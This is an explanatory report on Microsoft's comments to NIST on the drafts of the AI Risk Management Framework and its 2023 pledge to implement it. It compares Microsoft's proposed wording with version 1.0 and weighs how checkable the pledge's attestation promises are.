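# Microsoft and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework: its comments on the drafts and its 2023 pledge

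## What was NIST writing, and what did Microsoft tell it at the start?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, written for organisations that build or use AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023 after about eighteen months of public consultation. Microsoft filed three written responses during that consultation, between September 2021 and September 2022, drawing on its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. In 2023 it pledged to implement the framework and to attest in customer contracts to its alignment with the framework.

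### A voluntary framework, by order of Congress

NIST works on measurement, technical standards and related tools. It had already written voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy when Congress asked for one on AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act was part of a defence bill that Congress passed over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The act gave NIST's director two years from that date to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" (U.S. Code, 2020).

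So Congress chose the word "voluntary" before industry told NIST anything in the consultation. An organisation breaks no law by ignoring the framework. In March 2026 some members of Congress were still trying to require federal agencies to use it, through Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*.

NIST began with a request for information (RFI), a public call for written views, published in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 July 2021. It contained twelve questions and listed eight attributes that NIST wanted the framework to have. NIST then published a concept paper in December 2021, an initial draft in March 2022, a second draft in August 2022 and version 1.0 in January 2023. It also held three public workshops during this process.

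The working part of the finished document is its "Core". NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), sorts the work of risk management into four functions:

- Govern concerns the organisation as a whole: its policies, its training, and who answers for which decisions. It runs through the other functions.
- Map means working out what a particular system is for, whom it will touch and how it could go wrong, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
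- Measure means testing and monitoring the system for the risks that mapping turned up.
- Manage means deciding what to do about those risks (reduce, transfer, avoid or accept them) and planning for incidents.

Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories, 72 in all. Each subcategory describes, in one or two sentences, an outcome for the organisation to achieve. In Govern 2.3, for example, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". NIST doesn't specify how a company should achieve these outcomes. One company's board could vote on every high-risk launch, while another's chief executive could sign off on a policy once a year, and both companies could plausibly claim to meet Govern 2.3.

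NIST also wrote that the Core is not a checklist, and that some organisations may choose only some of the categories and subcategories. The framework therefore sets no minimum that a company must meet to be "aligned with the AI RMF". A promise to attest to alignment can mean a great deal or rather little, depending on which subcategories the company has adopted and what evidence it has for each.

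### Microsoft's own rules

By the time NIST asked for views, Microsoft had been running a responsible AI programme for some years. Microsoft (2021) described it that January in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*. The company had issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019 and tried it out with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams liked the worked examples. They also struggled with how open-ended the rules were, and asked for more concrete requirements. Microsoft was already previewing a second version to employees in January 2021, but did not publish it until June 2022, so its first letter to NIST describes a programme that was still changing. (It has since rewritten the Standard again.)

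The *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (Microsoft, 2022) sets out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each principle has goals, phrased as outcomes, and each goal lists the steps a product team must take. For example, the first accountability goal is that Microsoft's AI systems go through an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, the people it affects, and its likely benefits and harms. The team must complete the assessment early, typically while defining the product, and get approval from named reviewers before development starts. It must then revisit the document at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

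The impact assessment also includes questions to identify Sensitive Uses, which go to a further review. In 2021, a Sensitive Use meant a system that could adversely affect legal rights or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft handled more than two hundred of these reviews between July 2019 and January 2021. A review can end in a refusal. In an earlier case, the company turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, a use it had ruled out as early as 2018.

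A Transparency Note, the part of the system that customers see, describes what an AI service can and cannot do. Microsoft meant these notes to fall between marketing copy and technical documentation, and the first covered its face-recognition service. Version 2 of the Standard requires one for any platform service that outside customers or partners can use.

Three central groups ran all this. Aether, a committee of scientists and engineers, gave expert advice. The Office of Responsible AI set policy and handled the Sensitive Uses cases. RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering) built the rules into engineering tools. "Responsible AI Champs" in the engineering and sales teams spotted problems there and passed on the guidance.

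More than thirty people, including research scientists, lawyers and designers, wrote version 2, according to Microsoft's reference guide to it. In June 2022 Microsoft made the text of the Standard public, along with a guide to impact assessments, a collection of Transparency Notes and the form that teams fill in, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (Microsoft, 2022). Outsiders could not read completed assessments, so the release was much better evidence of what Microsoft required of its teams than of what the teams did.

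### The response of September 2021

NIST had first set a deadline of 19 August 2021 for answers to the RFI. NIST (2021) then extended it to 15 September, and Microsoft (2021) dated its *Response of Microsoft Corporation to NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* to that day. The company asked for an approach with five qualities:

1. It should be risk-based and focused on outcomes.
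2. It should take account of how varied AI technologies and their uses are, and weigh benefits and costs carefully.
3. It should respond to the different roles of the companies along the supply chain, and to the sociotechnical nature of AI, meaning that risk arises from a system's design together with how, where and by whom it is used.
4. It should work alongside existing frameworks and international standards.
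5. It should be forward-looking.

NIST's list of attributes in the Federal Register already included "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", consistency with other approaches, and regular updating. Microsoft endorsed these intentions in requests 1, 4 and 5 and went beyond them in requests 2 and 3.

On outcomes, Microsoft warned against fine-grained requirements, such as rules on the composition of datasets, because it expected them to be ineffective and to date quickly. That worry is reasonable for a document meant to cover every kind of AI, but it is slightly at odds with the company's own experience. Its pilot teams had found open-ended rules hard to apply, and Microsoft had responded by writing more specific ones. Microsoft partly acknowledged this in the letter, saying that NIST would have to balance flexibility against enough practical guidance, particularly for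 organisations just starting out.

In the letter, Microsoft also urged NIST to concentrate on the highest-risk uses and let lower-risk uses proceed with little hindrance. It defined "highest risk" in almost the same words it used internally to decide which uses needed a Sensitive Uses review, so it was in effect proposing its own screening rule for national use.

Microsoft's most striking comment was that, in complex applications, risk management may need to extend to full cost-benefit analyses in which "suboptimal and costly outcomes are characterized and tolerated" because of the value the system is expected to deliver overall. This is fairly ordinary risk management. The RFI itself listed accepting a risk among the ways to respond to it, and a rule that tolerated no bad outcomes would forbid most medicine and most software. A company that tolerates losses to itself is making a business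 decision, but if the losses fall on a patient or a job applicant and the gains go to the company or to other people, a positive total does not settle whether the deployment is acceptable. Elsewhere in the letter, Microsoft asked NIST to clarify whether the framework addressed risk to organisations or risk to users and individuals. The RFI had already named individuals, organisations and society, but the question was a good one, and the cost-benefit passage is much easier to accept if the risk is to organisations.

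Microsoft wanted the framework to align with NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, with the AI principles of the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries), and with several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It singled out ISO/IEC 42001, on systems for managing AI within an organisation, as a strong foundation. ISO had not yet published that standard, so NIST would have been aligning with a text that could still change. Microsoft had shown the same preference in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards*, its 2019 answer to an earlier NIST request, which urged the agency to work through existing standards bodies and avoid becoming one itself. The paper also listed contracts and attestation among the ways to show compliance with a norm, and Microsoft chose those two for its 2023 pledge.

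Microsoft also asked NIST to stay aligned with the proposed EU AI Act, which the European Commission had put forward in April 2021. Microsoft supported the proposal's focus on the highest-risk uses and its provision for companies to assess their own conformity, but it wanted changes, including that legal obligations should fall on "the entity best placed to meet them". NIST had said that the framework should be "law- and regulation-agnostic", usable under any legal regime. Microsoft seems to have wanted a closer relationship between the framework and the Act than that.

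The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, answered the same RFI and agreed with Microsoft on the broad approach. It too wanted a voluntary framework that would be interoperable with the European rules and stricter in sensitive areas (it named health care, lending, criminal justice and housing). It pressed NIST harder than Microsoft did on errors, asking it to analyse the consequences of each type. In a system that looks for cancer in MRI scans, for example, a false alarm leads to needless procedures and a missed tumour to late treatment. It also suggested using an existing congressional scorecard to make sure that federal agencies applied the framework. The think tank is only one respondent, but together with NIST's own list, its answer suggests that Microsoft's views on the general shape of the framework were mainstream in 2021. It made no request like Microsoft's third, on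 who in the supply chain should do what. NIST had noted in the RFI that people disagreed about who is responsible for making AI trustworthy at each stage.

### Who is best placed to deal with the risk?

Microsoft based its answer on the difference between the developer, which builds an AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. Many AI services are general-purpose, so a customer can build a text-analysis service, or one that detects anomalies in data, into almost anything, often alongside products from other suppliers. Microsoft argued that because the deployer understands the particular use, it is "the actor best placed to ultimately identify and mitigate risks" specific to that use. It said the developer should share with the deployer what it knows about the system's design and capability, and that how the two should divide responsibilities would vary by case.

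The letter gives the example of a restaurant that buys Microsoft's text-analysis service. If the restaurant uses it to pick out positive customer reviews and the software mistakes sarcasm for praise, the owner gets a slightly rosy view of the menu. A similar mistake could lead to someone missing out on a job if the restaurant used the same service to search CVs for key words and help shortlist applicants. The customer decides how to use the service, and Microsoft may never learn of that decision. The company added that customers' decisions matter even more when they "fine-tune" a model, that is, train it further on their own data.

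The argument is right for risks of this kind. Testing at Microsoft could not reveal that a particular restaurant had begun to screen applicants, and the restaurant, not Microsoft, can have a person read every CV or drop the idea. NIST accepted the factual premise in version 1.0, writing that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used".

But the restaurant's position is weaker than the example suggests. If the service picked out key words less reliably from CVs by people writing in a second language, a restaurant with forty applicants a year would probably never notice. To find out, it would need a large set of test CVs and someone who knew how to run the comparison, and even then it could not retrain the model. Microsoft could run the test once for all its customers. Under Microsoft's wording, the deployer has to find this risk because it arises from using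 the service for hiring, yet the developer has most of the knowledge and most of the ability to fix it.

Something like this had already happened with speech-to-text products. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) describes a March 2020 academic study of such products across the industry, which found error rates for some Black and African American communities nearly double those for white users. Microsoft concluded that its testing before release had not covered the diversity of people's speech well enough, and it brought in a sociolinguist and set about collecting more data. Customers who had bought the service were badly placed to find the fault or fix it themselves.

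The same post shows that a seller can do quite a lot to control how customers use its products. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice service makes a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. After a Sensitive Uses review, the company restricted who could buy it, defined the acceptable uses and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker had taken part. It also stopped offering face-analysis features that claimed to infer emotion, partly because experts did not agree on what "emotion" means. In these cases Microsoft did not leave the judgement to the deployer, and it did more as a developer than it asked of developers in its letter to NIST.

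On one page of the letter, Microsoft called the deployer "best placed" to handle the risks of a specific use. On another, it said that legal obligations under the EU Act should fall on the entity best placed to meet them. Microsoft did not connect the two statements, but together they imply that many duties should pass from the company that sells the system to the customer that buys it. That puts little burden on the customer in a voluntary framework, but in a statute it would decide who pays when the CV screening goes wrong.

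In version 1.0, NIST concluded that all the parties "share responsibilities" for a trustworthy system, and did not name one as best placed. It noted that technology from outside suppliers "may be complex or opaque", that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries different risks from those the developer considered. Sharing responsibility is fairer than assigning it all to one party, but it also makes the responsibility easy to neglect, and NIST did not specify which party should run the test on the CVs.

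Much then depends on the cooperation Microsoft offered, and in practice on its Transparency Notes. A restaurant can act if it learns from the note that the service performs worse for some groups. Version 2 of the Standard helps somewhat by requiring Microsoft's teams to tell customers about demographic groups for which performance may fall below the target minimum. But those teams choose which groups to test and where to set the minimum, and customers have to take the note largely on trust.

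## What did Microsoft ask NIST to change in 2022, and what did the final text keep?

NIST published two full drafts of the framework in 2022, and Microsoft commented on each on the last day allowed. Microsoft (2022) answered the initial draft on 29 April, and Microsoft (2022) answered the second draft on 29 September. It seems to have sat out the round before these, on the December 2021 concept paper. Neither letter refers to a comment on that paper, whereas a group of UC Berkeley researchers who wrote to NIST in every round list theirs. (This is weak evidence, since Microsoft had no particular reason to list its past letters.)

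By April 2022, Microsoft was proposing specific wording rather than the broad principles of its 2021 response. The table compares its main requests with version 1.0.

| Microsoft's request | Adopted? | What version 1.0 contains |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2022** | | |
| One list of trustworthiness characteristics, not three classes | Yes | A single list of seven |
| Join fairness with managing bias | Yes | One characteristic |
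| Join explainability with interpretability | Partly | One heading, two "distinct" characteristics |
| Rename Map "Identify" | No | Map |
| Measure the accuracy of human and AI together | Partly | A phrase in the text on accuracy |
| Guidance on testing | Partly | More outcomes on testing, no standard methods |
| Board oversight | Partly | A mention in an appendix |
| **September 2022** | | |
| A Govern subcategory on impact assessments | No | Related outcomes in Map and Govern |
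| A Govern subcategory on an inventory of AI systems | Yes, reworded | Govern 1.6 |
| Executives take responsibility for risk decisions | Yes, word for word | Govern 2.3 |
| Clearer developer and deployer duties | Partly | General statements |
| Methods for evaluating risk | Partly | Some risk factors and trade-offs |
| A roadmap | Yes | A promise of one |

### One list of characteristics

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 17 March 2022, divided the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience were "technical characteristics", under the direct control of designers and developers. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias were "socio-technical characteristics". Fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles".

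Microsoft worried that a company buying an AI system would see accuracy classified as under the developer's control and conclude that it didn't need to test accuracy itself. The worry was sound, but it also served Microsoft's interests, because a seller of general-purpose AI services benefits when its customers accept partial responsibility for accuracy.

NIST merged the classes in the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), published on 18 August. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of version 1.0, contains the final list of seven characteristics. Four are pairs: validity with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. The other three are safety, privacy and fairness, which now includes the management of harmful bias.

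Microsoft asked NIST to state three goals in the merged section on fairness. A system should give different demographic groups a similar quality of service, keep disparities small when it allocates resources or opportunities, and minimise stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups. These nearly match the fairness goals in the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft made public two months later. NIST left them out and kept its own account of bias as coming from institutions and society, data and computation, and human judgement. The omission made the framework less useful to anyone who has to check a system. A team can test a system against Microsoft's goals, for example by measuring whether a speech recogniser makes twice as many errors for one group as for another, but it can use a list of sources only to decide where to look for bias.

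Microsoft argued that people use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. NIST put the two under one heading but still defined them differently. Explainability is about how a system reached a decision, and interpretability is about why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

Microsoft asked NIST to rename the Map function "Identify" to match its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, so that a company using all three would see the same name for a similar step. NIST kept "Map" and gave no reason in version 1.0. That name arguably suits a function that also covers a system's purpose, its benefits and the first decision on whether to build it.

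### Definitions in Microsoft's words

Microsoft's April comments match the final text most closely in the definitions. In March, NIST had defined reliability as whether a model "consistently generates the same results". Microsoft pointed out that a reliable system should also be accurate and proposed "overall correctness of model operation under the conditions of expected use". NIST used that wording in August. In version 1.0, it changed "model" to "AI system" and kept the rest.

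Several other passages went the same way:

- Microsoft wrote that security and resilience are "related but distinct", that resilience is the ability to return to normal after an attack, and that security also includes ways to avoid one. In March NIST had treated the two as one thing. In August it adopted the distinction in nearly the same words, and added data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) to its list of concerns, as Microsoft had asked.
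- Microsoft asked NIST to explain that definitions of fairness may "shift depending on application". NIST added that phrase to a sentence it already had.
- Microsoft objected to a remark that the severity of privacy problems varies "among cultures and individuals", because companies might take it as permission to give privacy a low priority. NIST deleted the remark.
- Microsoft described sociotechnical risk as arising from technical choices together with "how a system is used, who operates it", and the social setting. A sentence built on that pattern is now on the first page of NIST's executive summary.

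NIST adopted one of Microsoft's sentences but changed its meaning. Microsoft had written that robustness "does not require that the system perform exactly as it does" under expected uses, as long as it minimises harm in unexpected conditions. In version 1.0, NIST wrote that a robust system must both perform as well in unexpected settings as in expected ones and minimise harm there. Suppose a speech recogniser built for quiet offices is installed in a factory. Under Microsoft's definition, it could perform worse there as long as it failed harmlessly, perhaps by asking the speaker to repeat the instruction. NIST's definition also requires it to work as well as it did in the office. Microsoft's version is more sensible, but NIST may have made the change deliberately, since it placed the sentence under an ISO definition of robustness as maintaining "its level of performance under a variety of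 circumstances".

### Testing the people along with the machine

Microsoft's most useful idea in April was about accuracy, which NIST had defined by how well a model captures a relationship in its training data. Microsoft replied that in many settings a person reads the model's output and then decides, so what matters is how accurate the person and the model are together. It cited research on clinical imaging to show that screen design and the order of work can change how much an AI system's advice sways people. A model that finds 95 tumours in 100 on its own could do worse in a hospital where tired radiologists dismiss its correct alarms, or better where they catch the five it misses. The hospital has to measure this, because the developer can't do so in its laboratory.

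In its August 2022 draft, NIST wrote that accuracy measures "should address" human-AI teaming; in version 1.0, it wrote that they "should consider" it. But none of the thirteen subcategories under Measure 2, the part of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) where organisations evaluate their systems, calls for testing the human and the system as a pair. The closest is Measure 2.3, which covers showing performance in conditions similar to those of deployment.

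NIST added more about the people who operate AI systems. Microsoft had asked that anyone overseeing a high-risk system meet a higher training standard and "demonstrate proficiency". Version 1.0 has three subcategories on this that the August draft lacked. Govern 3.2 covers the division of roles between people and AI systems, Map 3.4 covers operator proficiency, and Map 3.5 covers human oversight.

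Microsoft wanted standard testing methods and benchmarks, and pointed to NIST's long-running programme for comparing face-recognition software. The testing outcomes became much more detailed in the final text. The March draft had listed accuracy, privacy, safety, bias and other characteristics in a single subcategory, and most of these now have their own. But the Core does not specify which tests a company should run or what scores are good enough. NIST acknowledged in version 1.0 that experts did not yet agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, so it could hardly have supplied standard methods by January 2023.

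Microsoft's request for board oversight had a modest result. NIST's March draft did not mention boards. In the August draft, NIST added the board of directors to an appendix describing who does what. It kept the reference in version 1.0, but no subcategory gives the board a task.

In its April letter, Microsoft proposed that a person affected by an AI-informed decision with legal or similarly serious effects should receive meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and be able to contest it. This was probably the most protective request in the letter, and NIST added nothing in response. Version 1.0 does say that a monitoring plan should include "appeal and override", but that phrase was already in the March draft.

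### Three lines for the Govern function

In September, Microsoft concentrated on Govern and drafted three subcategories for it.

Microsoft proposed that executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks", and Govern 2.3 now uses its sentence word for word. NIST had written in March that leadership "considers" decisions about developing and deploying AI "ultimately to be their responsibility", and in August had narrowed this to decisions about risks. The idea was therefore NIST's own, and Microsoft called its edit "a slight reframing". The edit was still an improvement, because taking responsibility can leave evidence, such as a signature on a launch decision, while nobody can check what an executive considers to be their responsibility.

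The inventory was a larger addition because the August draft had no such subcategory. Microsoft proposed the wording "A mechanism is in place to inventory relevant AI systems", along with a duty to "ensure appropriate oversight for systems involved in high-risk scenarios". In version 1.0, Govern 1.6 begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" and requires only that the mechanisms be "resourced according to organizational risk priorities".

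NIST's version is broader in one respect, because it drops Microsoft's word "relevant." Microsoft had included the word because it doubted that a company could or should list every AI component, down to its email spam filter. But NIST also dropped the duty of oversight, which was the purpose of the list. A company could arguably satisfy Govern 1.6 with a spreadsheet of system names and nobody assigned to watch the dangerous ones.

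In April Microsoft asked NIST to encourage impact assessments, and in August NIST added a sentence on their value and a description of the people who carry them out. Microsoft's third proposal was then to add a subcategory under which "An impact assessment for relevant AI systems is completed", with the risks and mitigations written down, but NIST did not include one.

The Core still covers most of what goes into an impact assessment. Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents a system's purposes and its potential effects on people. Under Map 5.1, it documents how likely and how large each effect is, and under Govern 4.2, its teams document risks and communicate about impacts. A company can do all of this in separate files, at different times, without anyone reading and approving the whole. Microsoft's internal rules require a single document and a reviewer's approval before development starts.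 A customer or an auditor can ask to see a single document, so leaving out the impact assessment made the framework harder to check. The proposal was a good one, although Microsoft stood to gain from it because it already required these assessments and a competitor without them would have had to start.

### Who does what, and how to weigh a risk

Microsoft's position had shifted since 2021, when it called the deployer "best placed" to deal with the risks of a particular use. In September 2022 it wrote that developers and deployers should both map a system's potential impacts and test the system. It also said that deployers should train their staff and that developers should give deployers the performance information they need. Under this position, in the 2021 example of a restaurant that screens CVs with Microsoft's text-analysis service, both Microsoft and the restaurant should test the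 system.

NIST did not adopt this division of labour. In version 1.0 it added that "all parties and AI actors should manage risk" in the systems they develop, deploy or use. The Core has no separate columns for developers and deployers, and most of its subcategories apply to whichever organisation is using the framework.

In both letters Microsoft also asked for more help judging how serious a risk is. In April it said that each scenario has its own "baseline that all organizations will have to meet" and asked NIST to help identify these baselines. In September it suggested that NIST explain which factors make a system riskier, how to trade one characteristic off against another, and how to use tools such as the risk matrix, a grid that plots the likelihood of a harm against its severity.

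NIST supplied some of the explanation. In version 1.0 it wrote that a system may deserve earlier attention if it interacts directly with people, affects them through its outputs, or was trained on sensitive personal data. It also added examples of trade-offs, such as a privacy technique that makes a model less accurate when data are sparse. It set no baselines, and each organisation still decides how much risk to tolerate, within the law and any rules of its sector. NIST left the detail for particular uses to "profiles", versions of the framework adapted to a setting such as hiring, which others could help write.

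Microsoft's last request was for a roadmap of future work, and NIST promised one in the executive summary.

### How much of this was Microsoft's doing?

Microsoft said the second draft incorporated feedback "from Microsoft and others". NIST did not record in version 1.0 which comments led to which changes. It named several channels for feedback, including written comments, three workshops and "many small group meetings", so Microsoft's ideas could have reached the agency through more than one of them, and other people could have suggested the same ideas.

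NIST very likely took the wording of the definitions and of Govern 2.3 from Microsoft. The words were missing from one draft, appeared in a Microsoft letter, and were in NIST's next version. It is hard to believe that whole sentences matched by coincidence, especially the one on robustness. The same words could also be in someone else's comment, but the simpler explanation is that NIST's staff read Microsoft's letters and used the sentences they liked.

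NIST also borrowed wording from other commenters. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), by five researchers, proposed saying that organisations' efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and NIST used the phrase in version 1.0. The researchers also asked NIST to mention "abuse/misuse" in a passage on resilience, and to say that a product "to be deployed" must be shown to be safe, so that nobody would think safety testing could wait until after release. NIST made both changes. Its borrowing from Microsoft therefore shows that it read the comments carefully, not that it favoured one company.

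The case for Microsoft's influence is weaker on the changes of substance. The UC Berkeley researchers welcomed the end of the "confusing" three-way split of characteristics, so Microsoft was probably not alone in disliking it. Avanade, a consultancy that Accenture and Microsoft founded together, also urged NIST to separate security from resilience, but it is hardly independent of Microsoft. Govern 1.6, on the inventory, resembles Microsoft's sentence closely enough to suggest a connection, but a presidential order of December 2020 had already required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and NIST cited that order in both drafts for other purposes. Amazon Web Services (2022) also proposed line-by-line changes to the second draft. NIST had issued roadmaps with its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, so it may well have planned one here without prompting.

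Other commenters had different concerns. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group in Oxford, asked for more attention to unlikely but catastrophic harms, deliberate misuse, and the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. They also warned that a flaw in one large general-purpose model could spread to every product built on it. Microsoft's two letters are mostly about more immediate harms, which occur when a working product treats someone unfairly or a careless customer misapplies it. Neither letter discusses catastrophic risk or deliberate misuse by a system's own users. The omission of misuse is a little odd, because the Oxford and Berkeley comments both cited Microsoft's published guidance on assessing harm as an example of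 good practice on misuse.

NIST's concept paper included a passage on catastrophic risk. NIST removed it from the March draft, and Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to restore it. In August NIST added a new passage saying that if a system is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can bring the risk under control. The Berkeley researchers urged NIST to keep this sentence, perhaps the most demanding in the framework, and NIST kept it.

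The Oxford authors also feared that some organisations would apply the framework "in a box-ticking fashion", and wanted it to recommend an internal audit function to test whether the framework was working. NIST did not adopt this. The closest provision in version 1.0 is Measure 1.3, which calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so a company can meet it with its own staff.

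## What exactly did Microsoft promise in 2023?

On 25 May 2023, four months after NIST published the AI RMF, Microsoft promised to implement it. The company repeated the promise several times over the next two months, and the wording kept changing.

Microsoft first stated its pledge in a policy paper, *Governing AI* (2023), which combined proposals for governments with commitments by the company. The pledge was a response to the White House, which had recently met leading AI companies and asked them for commitments on safety. On 8 June Microsoft (2023) made a separate set of commitments to its customers. The fullest version of the pledge is in a paper dated 19 July (Microsoft, 2023), which lists fourteen commitments, the fourth of which concerns the AI RMF. Two days later the company announced the fourteen commitments in a blog post, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy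 AI*.

| Statement | Implementation | Attestation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May, policy paper | "so that all our AI services benefit from it" | None | "over the summer" |
| 8 June, customer commitments | Described as under way | "We will attest to how we are implementing" the AI RMF | None |
| 19 July, commitments paper | "ensure implementation of the AI RMF across Microsoft" | "attest to alignment with the AI RMF in our contracts with customers" | None |
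| 21 July, blog post | "broad-scale implementation" | None | None |

### Microsoft's own addition

Microsoft announced its fourteen commitments on the same day that the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The AI RMF pledge was Microsoft's own addition to those eight. The White House had noted that individual companies might promise more. The shared text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mentions the AI RMF only as an example of the standards that companies might develop together in a forum on frontier AI safety. Google or Anthropic could therefore have kept all eight commitments without adopting any of the framework's subcategories.

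Microsoft's May pledge also covers different products from the shared commitments. Where the shared commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market. In 2021, Microsoft gave the example of a restaurant using its text-analysis service to screen CVs. That service is far less powerful than those models, but it is one of Microsoft's AI services, so the May pledge covers it.

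Critics of the shared commitments asked who would enforce them. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from a privacy advocacy group, raised the same problem and called for enforceable rules. Microsoft's additional pledge was also voluntary, but a statement in a contract gives the customer something to hold the company to, and none of the eight shared commitments involved customers' contracts.

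### Which parts could someone check?

The scope of the promise changed between May and July. In May, Microsoft wrote that all its AI services would "benefit". That is easy to satisfy, since a service arguably benefits whenever the company improves its central policies, even if nobody re-examines that service. The July paper's phrase, "across Microsoft", is broader in one respect, because it would also cover any AI tool the company used internally, for example to sort its own job applicants. The blog post two days later used "broad-scale", which seems to allow exceptions, but the post was only a summary, so the July paper is the better guide to what Microsoft meant.

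Even the July paper has some oddly cautious wording. In the list of commitments, Microsoft "will implement" the framework, but in the explanation it "will commit to moving forward to ensure implementation", which is a weaker promise. The difference is probably due to clumsy drafting, but a reader who wanted to hold Microsoft to its word would do better to quote the list.

Only the May statement gave a date for the work, the summer of 2023, so anyone could reasonably have asked in October whether Microsoft had finished. The July paper gave no date for this work, although it did for other work. For example, Microsoft expected to finish the engineering for labelling AI-generated images by the end of 2023.

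Microsoft's promise to attest became stronger between June and July. In June, it said it would attest to *how* it was implementing the framework, which a company could do truthfully with the work only partly done. This was part of a new AI Assurance Program, whose exact details Microsoft had not described at launch, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Outlines AI Commitments to Customers* pointed out. In July, it promised to attest in contracts to its *alignment* with the framework, which is a claim about the result. A false statement in a contract is riskier than one in a blog post, because a customer who relied on it might have a legal claim.

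Microsoft didn't say which contracts it meant. The natural reading is that the statement would be in the standard terms for its AI services, so every customer would get it. On a narrower reading, only customers who asked for it would get it, and outsiders usually can't see privately negotiated contracts. Microsoft also didn't say whether the statement would cover the whole company or only the service the customer was buying. This would matter a lot to the restaurant, because a company can have excellent policies and still sell a service that nobody has tested on CVs.

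Microsoft also promised to publish an annual transparency report, which is the easiest part of the pledge to check. It said the report would cover how its governance systems worked and were developing, with case studies. It did not promise to report against the AI RMF, so the reports could leave readers unsure which of the framework's outcomes it had achieved.

Some of Microsoft's other commitments are more precise than the one on the framework. Microsoft promised to keep an internal inventory of its AI systems, which is roughly what Govern 1.6 calls for. It also promised that, before deploying a high-risk system, it would have experts from outside the product team attack it to find weaknesses (a practice called red teaming). That would partly meet Measure 1.3, which covers assessments by people who did not build the system. An auditor could ask to see the inventory, or the names of the testers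 and their reporting lines.

### Why "implement" is hard to test

No auditor could do the same for the framework as a whole, because each organisation chooses its own subcategories and NIST issues no certificate. If Microsoft had adopted forty of the 72 subcategories and judged the rest irrelevant or too costly, it could still have said that it had implemented the AI RMF without contradicting anything in the framework.

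"Implementation" could also reasonably refer to several quite different kinds of work. A company might write the matching subcategory beside each of its existing rules and change nothing. It might go further and write new rules wherever it found a gap. Or it might check whether its product teams follow the rules, which is the most expensive of the three and matters most to the people the products are used on.

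In May, Microsoft wrote that its Responsible AI Standard was "closely aligned with the framework already". That is plausible, given how much of the framework's wording resembles the company's own comments. But it makes the pledge harder to assess, because Microsoft didn't identify the remaining gaps, so we can't tell how much work it planned for the summer. A list of the subcategories that the Standard did not yet meet would have shown this, and a second list in the autumn would have shown what had changed.

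Microsoft evidently knew that the framework set no minimum, because in both the May and July papers it proposed that federal suppliers attest to meeting "a minimum bar for implementation", which a new office at NIST could define. So when Microsoft promised its customers a statement of alignment, no one had yet decided how much alignment was enough.

### What Microsoft asked of the government

The minimum bar was part of a larger plan to spread the AI RMF through federal purchasing, which Microsoft wanted the president to start by executive order. It made three main proposals:

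- Agencies buying AI for "critical decision systems" (those that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services) would buy only from suppliers that had attested to meeting the minimum bar. The suppliers would attest for themselves, as some already did for cybersecurity.
- A new AI RMF Program Office at NIST would promote the framework across the agencies, give continuing guidance and possibly set the bar.
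- The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for agencies, would write voluntary standard contract language based on the framework.

It also suggested training for procurement officials and a requirement that agencies apply the framework to AI they develop themselves.

Microsoft proposed something stricter for Europe. In June, its president suggested in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023) that public buyers of high-risk systems could make suppliers prove "via third-party audits" that they met international standards. This may be partly because auditors can certify a company against some international standards but not against the AI RMF. Still, Microsoft asked for self-attestation in the United States when it could have asked for outside assessors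 once NIST had set its minimum bar.

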